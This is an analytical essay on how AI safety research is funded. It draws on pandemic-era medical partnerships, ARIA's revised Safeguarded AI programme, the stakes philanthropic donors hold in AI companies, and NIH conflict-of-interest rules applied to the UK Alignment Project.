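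NIH launched a larger partnership, Accelerating COVID-19 Therapeutic Interventions and Vaccines (ACTIV), on 17 April 2020. The FNIH coordinated it, as it had AMP. Eight government agencies, twenty drug companies and four non-profits took part (Draghia-Akli, Read and Hughes, 2024, *Overview of ACTIV trial-specific lessons learned*). The partners reviewed more than 800 possible treatments and tested 37 of them in over 26,000 people. They used 11 master protocols, which are trial plans that let researchers test several treatments without writing a new protocol for each. Some treatments worked, and the trial data contributed to emergency approvals. Others failed, and those results helped doctors stop using treatments that did nothing or caused harm.

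The virus also changed while ACTIV was running. Antibody treatments that helped patients early in the pandemic lost much of their effect against later variants. This is the closest medical parallel to a safety method that works on one AI model and fails on its successor. ACTIV responded by continuing to test against new variants and developing several kinds of treatment at once.

RECOVERY, the most successful British trial, owed little to the Accelerator. It took nine days to set up and had its first results within 100 days, according to the trial's own account. It showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, and hospitals began giving it to COVID-19 patients within hours. The drug saved an estimated one million lives over the next nine months, according to *Two years on* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Two British public funders, UKRI and the National Institute for Health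 and Care Research, provided most of the initial money, which came to only £2.1 million, so a large coalition was not essential to speed.

### What had to exist beforehand

Researchers knew early in 2020 which virus caused Covid-19. *Preparing better* (Adam, Buchman and colleagues, 2024) reports that within days of Chinese scientists publishing its genetic sequence, others had identified the first possible drugs and vaccines. Researchers also had a clear outcome to measure. Patients in hospital usually recovered or died within weeks, so RECOVERY could compare treatments in a single spring. The M72 researchers have to follow people for up to four years because tuberculosis develops so slowly.

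Researchers could also start with drugs that doctors already used for other diseases. People had taken chloroquine since the 1950s, and dexamethasone was an old drug too. The Accelerator's founders thought an approved drug could reach patients in about a year and newer compounds would take longer.

ACTIV's experience shows most clearly how much depended on organisations that already existed. Keshtkar-Jahromi, Adam and colleagues (2024), in *ACTIV trials*, describe the networks of hospitals and researchers behind each trial:

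| Trial | Existing network | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ACTIV-1 | A standing group of medical research centres, but not yet the full network the trial needed | Started four months later than ACTIV-2 and ACTIV-3 |
| ACTIV-2 | An AIDS trials group founded in 1987 | Enrolled 4,043 people in seven countries |
| ACTIV-3 | An HIV research network from the 1990s, joined by several others | The groups worked as one team from June 2020 |
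| ACTIV-4A | Partnered with a pneumonia trial planned in 2011, whose protocol had a section for pandemics | Produced results within months |
| ACTIV-5 | A new mixture of old and inexperienced sites | Needed more training and lacked cohesion |

The comparison is informal, since the trials also differed in their patients and treatments. But Draghia-Akli and colleagues likewise say that existing networks were probably the most important factor in running the trials efficiently. In its account of the pandemic, the British government similarly credits existing research bodies and linked health data. According to *Chapter 9*, these helped two public funders issue a call for research on 4 February 2020, four days after the first British case. The health research agency also paused the launch of most other studies, which freed staff but delayed research on other diseases.

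ACTIV was less orderly than you would guess from its numbers. When ACTIV began, many experienced hospitals were already running trials for drug companies. Adam and colleagues call the early response "swift and sizeable, yet uncoordinated" and think three master protocols could have done the work of 11. They recommend preparing target product profiles and clinical endpoints before the next pandemic, so that researchers don't have to negotiate them during it.

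AI safety has only some of these advantages. It has no equivalent to the count of deaths that settled the dexamethasone question, and few methods with a long record of safe use. But an AI experiment may take days or weeks, and researchers don't have to recruit patients. Much of the time goes into choosing grantees, agreeing on confidentiality and arranging access to models. Funders can shorten all of these steps. They could keep a group of vetted researchers under contract, with computing accounts and standard terms that companies have already accepted, so that the group could begin work within days of an incident. Draghia-Akli and colleagues recommend much the same for medicine, including template contracts and steady funding to keep the networks active between emergencies.

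### The case for patience

If Erdil is right, a seven-year programme would have a 71 percent chance of finishing in time, so a field that funds only two-year projects would make a serious mistake by neglecting theory, training and long studies. Short grants also make it hard for a university to hire permanent staff. The HIV network behind ACTIV-2 was 33 years old when the pandemic began, and nobody could have built it in March 2020. The consultancy Technopolis similarly credited Britain's fast response to decades of public investment, according to UKRI's *Report reveals impact of COVID-19 research and innovation funding*.

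The pandemic therefore supports both building institutions over the long term and running short projects, because funders used old institutions to do quick projects. A funder who is unsure about timelines could copy this by paying for permanent teams whose individual projects each last a few months. The teams would be useful in 2040, and the projects could produce something before the end of 2027. Uncertainty about timelines is a reason to avoid a programme like AMP's, which spends two years on planning before any research begins.

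AI development might also be slowed deliberately. The forecasts for 2027 assume that it won't be, but Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown, as does Christiano. A pause would make *M* larger and long programmes more attractive. But a funder can't count on one, and it would be of little use for safety unless researchers were ready to use the extra time.

### Whether AI can shorten the research

AI may also speed up the safety work. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann mentioned a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If safety researchers can delegate work on this scale, a two-year project might take far less time.

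How much AI helps depends on which parts of a project it can speed up. Suppose it makes AMP's five years of research go 1.7 times as fast, Lifland and colleagues' figure for AI's effect on Anthropic's overall progress. The research would then take just under three years. If planning still took two years, the whole project would take about five years instead of seven, and with an *M* of 2, its chance of finishing first would rise from 9 to 18 percent. Skipping the planning and doing the research at its old speed would help about as much.

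Outside researchers may gain less than this. A frontier AI company can use its own unreleased models and computers, whereas a university team has to wait for public versions and pay for them. AI will let safety researchers catch up only if it helps their work more than it helps capabilities research. Checking the results may also become the slowest step. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than teams of people used to write in months, while the ability to verify it has not kept pace. This is a particular problem if the AI doing the safety research might be misaligned, because people would then have to check its work on the subject where they trust it least.

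### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that also backs the Alignment Project, changed its Safeguarded AI programme because AI advanced faster than the agency had planned for. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could work in critical areas under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to use powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that verify its safety. Technical Area 1 of the programme would build the mathematical tools, and Technical Area 2 would fund a team to develop AI that could use them.

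In 2025 ARIA called off its search for that team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explained in ARIA's interview that recent frontier models had all been more capable than expected. ARIA now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the needed skills soon, so a special team would add much less. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would win. A colleague then suggested stopping, and ARIA's chief executive agreed. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's funding page on ARIA's site, lists the original Technical Area 2 as cancelled.

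ARIA had set aside £18 million for adapting AI models, but moved that money to the mathematical tools. The programme had mainly been about controlling physical systems, and it now also covers software, hardware and cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that its software is correct. Shorter timelines were part of the reason, because researchers can learn from a failure much faster in software than in a power grid.

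Ammann, who now directs the programme, also writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore shifted its attention to making society more resilient, for instance by securing important software. That change would have made sense even if AI had advanced as ARIA expected in 2024.

The decision probably saved public money, since ARIA would otherwise have paid for abilities that companies were about to develop anyway. But teams that had prepared applications presumably lost their work, and the new plan relies on companies' models becoming good at mathematical proof without ARIA's help. If researchers can't use those models freely, the tools will be less useful.

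ARIA could change course after a few conversations because the programme was its own. The Alignment Project has 16 backers, who may disagree about timelines as much as Erdil and Kokotajlo do. Any backer might object if a programme it had paid for changed its purpose. Co-funders could avoid some of the delay from such objections by deciding at the start who may stop a line of research and where the unspent money should go.

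## Whether philanthropic money is independent of the industry

A medical coalition can usually find at least one large donor with no stake in the drug companies. Most of the Gates Foundation's money came from Microsoft and from Warren Buffett's investment company, Berkshire Hathaway, so a profitable vaccine for GSK doesn't make the foundation noticeably richer. AI safety has few donors like this, because much of its philanthropic money comes, or soon will come, from people who own shares in AI companies. Medicine has had the same problem, and one of its largest foundations solved it by selling its drug company shares.

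### Two foundations built on drug companies

Wellcome, which is paying for part of the M72 trial, once owned a drug company. Henry Wellcome, who had built the company, died in 1936 and left it to trustees, who were to spend its profits on medical research. They kept all the shares until 1986, when they sold about a quarter of them on the stock market. In 1992 they reduced their holding to about 40 percent, and in 1995 they sold the rest to a rival, Glaxo, which later became part of GSK. Wellcome therefore does not depend on GSK's profits, although it is co-funding a vaccine that GSK developed.

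The old holding created a real conflict of interest. The company made AZT, the first drug for HIV. In 1993 Concorde, a trial run by British and French public bodies, found that giving AZT to people before they had symptoms did not help them live longer. Doctors needed to know this, but it was bad for the company's sales, and therefore for the charity that held shares in it and existed to support medical research.

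The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark still controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Through a holding company, it owns about 28 percent of the company and has about 77 percent of the votes, and its statutes forbid it from selling the shares that give it control. In 2024 the foundation, Wellcome and the Gates Foundation each promised $100 million over three years to a joint programme of health research. Part of the programme concerns nutrition, which is fairly close to Novo Nordisk's business of treating diabetes and obesity. The other two donors have no reason to protect that business, which is a good argument for including them.

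### Where AI safety donors got their money

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from other donors.

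Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They have not disclosed which one. The transfer removes their private gain, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Any of their Facebook fortune still in Meta shares depends on another AI developer.

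Much larger sums may follow. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, with a large stake in the company, and Anthropic went public in November 2026.

| Source of money | What it consists of | Estimated value | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI, plus rights to more shares | $167 billion | Gave about $41 million in 2025 |
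| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | $74 billion | No timetable for grants |
| Anthropic staff | Pledged shares, which the company matches | $70 billion | Most staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their own shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding |

The OpenAI figures come from a tax filing for 2025 that the New York Times obtained, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) or are calculated from figures in it. They use the 23 November share price of $87.64, except for the founders' pledge, which is valued at the offer price of $83.

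Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for donations from Anthropic's staff, and the founders have not chosen recipients. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers four areas: the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the whole programme. Even so, 1 percent of what Anthropic and its staff, excluding the founders, have committed would be about $1.4 billion, some 40 times the Alignment Project's budget.

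### The donor's interest in the company

The OpenAI Foundation resembles the Novo Nordisk Foundation in that it owns shares in a company and appoints its directors. Most other donors with AI shares have a weaker form of the conflict of interest a company has when it funds research on itself. An Anthropic engineer who gives away most of her shares has little financial stake left, but she may still believe in the company and want it to succeed.

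Personal ties make the two sides harder to separate. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026, which recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits best placed to do such reviews, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

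Some possible reviewers have rules about taking money linked to the industry. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has usually been stricter in practice. As of March 2026, others, including the Center for AI Safety, had no published policy on donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

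A reviewer's rules can't prevent bias in the choice of what to fund. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies prefer solutions that improve their own finances and research that suits their strengths, such as tests of dangerous capabilities. Donors who made their money at those companies may share these preferences without noticing. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore has an interest in the matter, and a funder can have many reasons for turning down a campaign group. But if all the large donors had similar doubts about a pause, the result would be industrial selection even if no company had given any money.

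A donor's shares can also give them a reason to criticise a competitor. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, and a Redwood researcher later took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI. Someone with a stake in Anthropic would lose little if OpenAI looked bad. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the idea that it is "the Anthropic Foundation" and told Smith that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stakes in the companies' rivalry. That would be easier to judge if Coefficient published the size of its main donors' AI holdings.

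### When AI shares fall

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. The first weeks of trading in Anthropic's shares suggest how unstable this funding could be. The fund, the staff pledges and the company's matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion on the first day and $144 billion four days later. By 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price, the same commitments would be worth about $197 billion.

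AI safety organisations suddenly lost a big donor in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. FTX had promised many of them grants through its Future Fund. Some never received their money, and others faced demands to return it. FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic, and that stake was sold for $884 million to help repay FTX's customers (Fortune, 2025). Once received, donations from Anthropic's staff should be safer, since nobody can reclaim a gift of honestly earned shares just because the price has fallen, but donations that a charity is still expecting are no safer than FTX's were.

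A coalition normally protects its grantees against the loss of one donor. Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, but that did little harm to Wellcome or the Gates Foundation. The protection disappears if all the donors own similar shares. Suppose three donors each promise $10 million a year, and each has a 20 percent chance every year of losing so much that it gives nothing. The table shows how likely the coalition is to receive each total.

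| How the donors' fortunes move | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separately | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| All together | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Two together, one separately | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |

The programme receives an average of $24 million in every case. Donors whose fortunes move together provide the full budget more often than independent donors do, but they also leave the programme with nothing in 20 percent of years, compared with about 0.8 percent for independent donors. A single unconnected donor reduces that 20 percent to 4 percent. But if the programme needs $20 million to keep its staff, that donor makes no difference, because the chance of receiving less is still 20 percent.

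In practice, AI companies' share prices don't always move together. On 23 November, American technology shares rose by about 6 percent on good news for the chip maker Nvidia, while Anthropic's fell by 1.4 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete, so one may gain when the other loses a customer. But a general loss of confidence in AI would probably hurt both.

Donors can reduce the danger by selling shares, as Wellcome did. The OpenAI Foundation says it will spend $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research. That is about 15 percent of its stake at the end of 2025, so it could sell that much, put the proceeds in safer investments and keep its promise whatever happened to OpenAI. Selling so many shares might lower the price. Anthropic's founders may have to wait up to a year after the listing before they can sell most of theirs. The larger obstacle is probably that people who expect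 AI to transform the economy don't want to sell early. Selling also wouldn't remove the exposure completely, since any broad portfolio of American shares is now heavily invested in AI.

### Money that grows with the danger

There is also a good argument for keeping the shares, a strategy investors call mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the risks rise, and the share prices of the companies responsible probably rise too. A donor who holds those shares then has the most money when safety research is most urgent. If AI advances less than expected, the donor loses money, but the risks are also lower.

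Holding AI shares could increase the good a donor does. Suppose AI is equally likely to boom or slump, and a dollar of safety research does three times as much good in a boom. A donor with AI shares gives $40 million in a boom and $10 million in a slump, while a donor with safer investments gives $25 million either way. If a dollar spent in a slump does one unit of good, the first donor's gifts do 65 million units of good on average, and the second's do 50 million.

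The argument fails if the shares fall because of the danger from AI. A serious accident could frighten investors and make research more urgent. If a dollar instead does three times as much good in the slump, the donor with AI shares produces only 35 million units, while a donor with safer investments still produces 50 million. Shares could also fall because competition had reduced profits, while the models kept improving. A donor who finds both stories plausible might keep some AI shares but hold enough cash to cover several years of promised grants.

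### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that had existed for about a month. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant is more than four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project's 16 backers had raised.

Resolution plans to use AI systems to help with alignment theory, and to test the results in small and medium-sized experiments. It argues that current models can now make real progress on theory, and that researchers are less likely to fool themselves with a proof than with a rising test score. According to its announcement, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. These conditions thus concern its growth, not whether its methods work. It will pass a small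 part of the base on to other researchers.

Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project's first round took almost seven months. If the median wait for advanced AI is two years, a delay of about five months would reduce by about 13 percent a project's chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives. The comparison is a little unfair, since Coefficient had only one application to consider.

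Resolution's size could be an advantage. It wants many researchers in related areas to work closely together, which is hard to achieve with 60 separate awards of at most £1 million. It also pays well above academic salaries, though it can't match the shares that frontier AI companies offer. But Coefficient has committed a very large sum on the strength of one group's judgement, and Resolution will have no other funder at first. If Coefficient lost confidence, or its donors lost their money, the whole organisation would be at risk. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later, but the two it mentions, the OpenAI Foundation and donors enriched by Anthropic's listing, both owe their wealth to AI companies.

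### What co-funding still adds

Governments and philanthropists no longer need each other just to raise a sum like the Alignment Project's, but a public partner can still provide legitimacy. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* that large foundations exercise power with the help of tax relief and without having to answer to voters or customers. He and Berger debated AI wealth in July 2026 at an event described in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger told Smith that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical case but no majority behind them, and that governments move too slowly to set up AI safeguards on their own.

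Berger is probably right that philanthropists should start such work, since Coefficient was funding AI safety long before most governments took an interest. Public money matters more once the results affect the law, because a company could dismiss a critical study as the work of a rival's shareholders. That would be harder if an elected government had helped choose and fund the study.

Access is a weaker reason for a coalition. Resolution can buy the computing power that many Alignment Project teams receive as credits. It can't buy the right to inspect an unreleased model, but joining a fund with OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't guarantee that either. Redwood's researcher saw OpenAI's records because OpenAI invited METR's team, not because Redwood's funder had a joint programme with the company.

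Co-funding should also involve more people in deciding what to fund. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only about 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving has said that it provides a large share of the field's philanthropic funding, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can lead Coefficient's main donors to give about a dollar more.

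Funders can achieve this without forming a coalition. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured over $30 million in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Separate decisions may even work better than joint ones for unusual ideas. Suppose each of three funders has an independent 30 percent chance of liking an odd but good proposal. If the researchers can apply to each funder separately, they have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one supporter. If the funders decide together by majority vote, the chance of approval is 22 percent. Bad proposals benefit from separate decisions in the same way, so this approach suits small exploratory grants better than grants as large as Resolution's. The advantage also shrinks if the funders think alike, which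 is likely when so few people make the decisions and many of their donors made their fortunes at the same companies.

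## Which governance rules carry over

NIH revised its rules for working with donors after the scandal over the trial of moderate drinking. AI safety has fewer independent donors than medicine, so the rules its funds adopt matter even more. Many of NIH's changes would work in any field, but others depend on things that AI safety lacks.

### What NIH changed in 2018

In December 2018 NIH reported to the advisory committee whose working group had criticised the trial. Much of the report is plans and draft forms, so it is better evidence of what NIH intended than of what its staff later did.

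An NIH institute that wants the FNIH to raise money for a project has to submit a request form. On the revised form, which the institute's director signs, staff must name the possible donors and describe any earlier emails, calls or meetings with them. They must also state whether they discussed scientific goals, data or funding, and what each donor might gain from the project. The proposal for the drinking trial had left such meetings out.

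NIH also changed how its institutes write calls for applications. An institute should present each planned call at a public meeting before issuing it. Outside scientists can give advice at a workshop, but they should not help write the call. The drinking trial's future leaders had helped write the call for that trial. If the workshop isn't webcast, the institute should at least publish the list of participants, the slides and a summary.

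NIH has 27 institutes and centres, and a donor that one of them rejects could try another. NIH therefore planned to keep a central record of partners that an institute had turned down for non-scientific reasons, such as a risk to its reputation. Company scientists could advise on a trial, but NIH would make the final decisions about its design and data analysis.

### The ten criteria

NIH's science policy office and a joint NIH–FNIH committee each score a proposed partnership on ten criteria, giving one point or none for each. The scoring sheet has a space for the total but no pass mark.

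The total score would be a poor guide anyway. The drinking trial fitted its institute's mission, addressed a real scientific question and had a budget, a timetable and a main outcome. With hindsight, it might have scored seven out of ten, failing only on how staff approached the donors, conflicts of interest and transparency, but those three failures were enough to end it.

The Alignment Project isn't required to meet NIH's criteria, but they are a useful check on its public documents. In the table, "not stated" means those documents don't settle the question.

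| NIH criterion, shortened | Alignment Project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fits the agency's mission | Met | The UK AI Security Institute studies serious risks from AI |
| 2. The director vouches for the project and for how staff approached partners | Not stated | Ministers promoted the fund, but nobody has described the first contacts with donors |
| 3. No partner has a contrary mission | Met | No backer has a declared purpose that conflicts with safety research |
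| 4. Meets a need without duplicating other work | Met | The Institute chose topics that it thought the field underrated |
| 5. Has milestones and a completion date | Not stated | Each grant has them, but the fund as a whole has published neither |
| 6. Defines its expected outcomes | Not met | The fund has two broad research questions |
| 7. The budget shows each side's contribution | Not stated | The public figures cover only the total and two of the companies |
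| 8. Combines resources from several sectors | Met | Backers offer cash, computing credits, investment and expert help |
| 9. Has no conflict of interest, or manages it adequately | Not met | Companies may score research that could affect them, with no published safeguard |
| 10. Is transparent where possible | Met | The fund names its backers, advisers and grantees, though it has no published conflict policy |

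The Alignment Project thus scores five, or eight if its private papers satisfy the three criteria marked "not stated".

Some of these marks are debatable. NIH's third criterion is about an organisation's purpose, and few companies have harm as their purpose. Building ever more powerful models therefore probably doesn't give a company a contrary mission, though a critic of the AI race could argue that it does. Companies' commercial interests fall under the ninth criterion.

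The fund's failure to name outcomes that someone could check is the easier one to excuse. The UK AI Security Institute describes the fund's two questions as how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Neither is a checkable outcome, but the field has no agreed endpoint, and a fund that had to promise one might have settled on a misleading benchmark. The failure on conflicts of interest is more serious because the fund could correct it now.

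### The Alignment Project's own rules

In its answers to applicants, the UK AI Security Institute says conflicts of interest "will be considered" from the first stage of assessment. It does not define a conflict or say who must withdraw from a decision because of one. It is more careful about its own staff, and keeps those who act as research sponsors off the final panel so they can't argue for projects they helped write. The panel makes recommendations, and a selection board decides.

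There is no similar rule for donors. The UK AI Security Institute lets them score applications, with no exception for a company whose own model a project would test. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund can support. That is plausible, since OpenAI joined late in the round. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the fund from the start, and neither they nor the Institute has said whether the two companies scored any proposals.

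The fund also has seven outside advisers. The UK government describes the advisory board as leading the project, while the AI Security Institute says the advisers will "guide the direction and research focus". One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but the government lists him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which received one of the grants. None of this shows that an adviser favoured anyone, and such ties are unavoidable in a field this small. But the published rules don't cover whether advisers see applications, or what they must do when they have an interest in one.

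The Institute told applicants that any restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and who was paying for it, and that projects with venture capital might have extra ones. Under the standard contract published by its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), DSIT pays the costs of publishing results and has no explicit right to block publication, but grantees do not have to publish. Grantees must manage their own conflicts of interest, but the contract does not address those of the fund's donors. It covers only the projects that DSIT pays for, and other backers may use different terms.

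### Rules that carry over

Several of the medical rules concern only who pays, who decides and who can see the results. An AI safety fund could adopt them with little change because they don't depend on a product to sell or an agreed endpoint.

**Donors should not select or review projects.** One donor's biased score could easily decide the fate of a proposal near the cut-off. If one of five reviewers is a donor who gives a proposal 3 out of ten instead of 7, the average falls by 0.8 points. Without donors, the panel would lose some expertise, because a company's scientists may know that an idea has already failed in private research. They could still tell the panel so in writing, and the applicants could reply. Some companies might give less if they had no vote, but OpenAI's statement suggests that at least one large donor doesn't need one.

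**Donors should commit their money before they know who will receive it, and should not be able to take it back.** This rule would have stopped the NFL from withdrawing over a researcher it disliked. Applied strictly, though, it would have cost the Alignment Project the £12 million brought by backers who, according to the UK AI Security Institute, joined by February 2026, after the panel had received full proposals. At the average award of about £450,000, that is enough for about 27 of the 60 projects. A better version would let late donors fund more proposals but not choose which ones. The panel would rank the proposals first, and the new money would go to the next ones in order.

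The best objection to irrevocable money is that a donor needs a way to leave a badly run fund. The donor could leave after each round, as long as it had already paid for that round's grants.

Governments should accept the same limits. DSIT's contract lets it reduce a grant or change its scope with reasonable notice, and end it for any reason with 30 working days' notice. DSIT can also act against a grantee whose employee "brings the Authority into disrepute". These terms protect taxpayers, but they would worry a researcher whose findings might embarrass a minister or a company the government wanted to please. For such research, the contract could limit early termination to cases of fraud, serious breach or failure to do the work.

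**Grantees should publish all their results.** A fund can easily prevent selective publication. The Alignment Project already requires a final report from every grantee, so it could put those reports online, including the ones on methods that failed.

AI safety has a stronger reason than most medical research to allow exceptions to a publication rule, because a paper on how to defeat a safeguard could help criminals. Somebody independent of the donors should therefore decide on any delay, set an end date for it and publish at least the project's title and the reason for the delay. The publication rule would also put off some investors, who may want to keep a promising method secret. The fund could pay for commercial projects separately and label them as such.

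**The fund should publish how much each donor gives.** The public register for the drinking trial listed NIAAA but not the alcohol companies. DSIT's contract could cause a milder version of this problem because it requires grantees to acknowledge the government and name the programme, but not to list the programme's other backers. One sentence in each paper naming them would be enough. Disclosure may make readers unfairly distrust good research that a company helped fund, but they would probably distrust it more if a journalist revealed the funding later.

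**No donor should provide more than a set share.** OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21 percent of the Alignment Project's budget. If the other backers still gave £21.4 million, a 25 percent limit would let OpenAI give up to £7.1 million. A 10 percent limit would allow only £2.4 million, so the fund would have to turn away £3.2 million, enough for about seven average grants.

A limit on each donor doesn't help much if several donors want the same thing. Four AI companies could each give slightly less than 25 percent and together provide nearly the whole budget. A second limit, on the industry's total share, would deal with this, but the fund would have to put a price on computing credits and other in-kind support to apply it.

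NIH's three procedural reforms would also carry over. A log of contacts with donors would take little work to keep. The UK AI Security Institute talks to AI companies constantly because it tests their models, so it would have to log only conversations about the fund, or the record would be too long to be useful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar institutes in ten other countries, so a shared list of refused donors would now make sense. The list should give the reason for each refusal, and donors should be able to respond, because one institute's mistake could otherwise spread to all of them.

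Discussing a call publicly before its release delays it. NIH allows an institute to publish its workshop materials as late as 30 days before the call. If an AI safety fund waited a month for comments, and the median wait for advanced AI was two years, each project's chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives would fall by about 3 percent. That reduction seems acceptable for a large call on a disputed subject. A short online comment period would be enough for a £50,000 pilot study.

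### Rules that need changing

#### Milestones

DSIT reviews each grant every month and normally pays in arrears. This catches a failing project early, but if all 60 projects reported monthly, staff would have 720 reports a year to read. Monthly reviews also suit some research badly. A team training a series of models can show progress every month, whereas a mathematician may have nothing to show for five months and a proof in the sixth. Reviews should follow the natural steps of the work, such as the end of an experiment, with a simple check on spending in between. A team in trouble could then go unnoticed for longer.

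DSIT can also redefine a project's performance measures after a review. A vaccine trial would lose most of its value if its funder changed the endpoint halfway through, but an alignment team may discover that its original question made no sense. The contract should allow the change and require the team to publish the old measure, the new one and any results it had seen before the switch, so that readers can tell a sensible correction from an attempt to hide a failure.

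#### Renewal periods

Medical partnerships often run for five years. The Alignment Project recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects, and 4 to 6 months for those the Institute funds directly. Shorter grants suit a fast-moving field, but renewal has to be quick too. If it took as long as the first application round, a team with a one-year grant would have to reapply in about its fifth month, before it had much to report.

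A fund could instead decide on renewals within a few weeks, using the agreed tests and one or two outside reviewers. That would favour existing teams over new ones, so the fund should reserve some money for newcomers. Frequent renewals also give a disappointed donor more chances to end a project quietly, so it is more important that donors have no vote on renewals.

#### Access instead of cash

NIH has long accepted compounds, devices and expert advice from companies, and its 2018 report treats these as a normal part of partnership. An AI safety fund also has to accept access to companies' models, because some research is impossible without it. But while a compound stays the same after delivery, a company that provides a model over the internet can change it or switch it off during a study, and may be able to see what researchers ask it.

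The dependence can be large. If OpenAI and Anthropic supply all the credits and access planned for the British biosecurity laboratory, they will provide two-thirds of its resources in a form only they can deliver.

A fund should therefore accept access to a model only on written terms that specify the version, how long it stays available, what the company may record, and what the researchers may publish. The terms should also require the company to give notice before withdrawing access. Negotiating them would take time, and some companies would refuse. A company could reasonably object that it can't guarantee access to a model with a newly discovered security flaw. The terms could allow an emergency withdrawal if the company explained it publicly and kept a copy of the model, so that researchers could finish the study once the flaw was fixed.

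### Shared control of the agenda

In AMP, a Pfizer executive co-chaired the committee that approved new projects. This was defensible because the companies wanted to know which drug targets were sound and planned to use the answers. An AI safety fund could give companies a similar role in choosing which training methods to study. It should not do so for research on the companies themselves, because a company with a vote on the agenda can prevent a study even if it has no influence over the results.

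Social media research suggests how an industry might use that power. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter also funded or helped with research on small prompts that discourage users from sharing false or harmful posts. Such prompts may well help, but researchers who mostly study user behaviour will learn little about whether the product should work differently. The equivalent in AI safety would be a research agenda with many projects on criminals and careless users and few on how companies decide that a model is ready for release.

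If companies have no vote, the fund loses some of their knowledge. Their staff often see a new kind of failure months before anyone else, and a committee of outsiders might spend money on problems companies have already solved. HEI reduces a similar problem by asking its sponsors what they want to know, but it decides for itself what to fund. An AI fund could do the same and publish the companies' suggestions, so outsiders could see which ones it followed.

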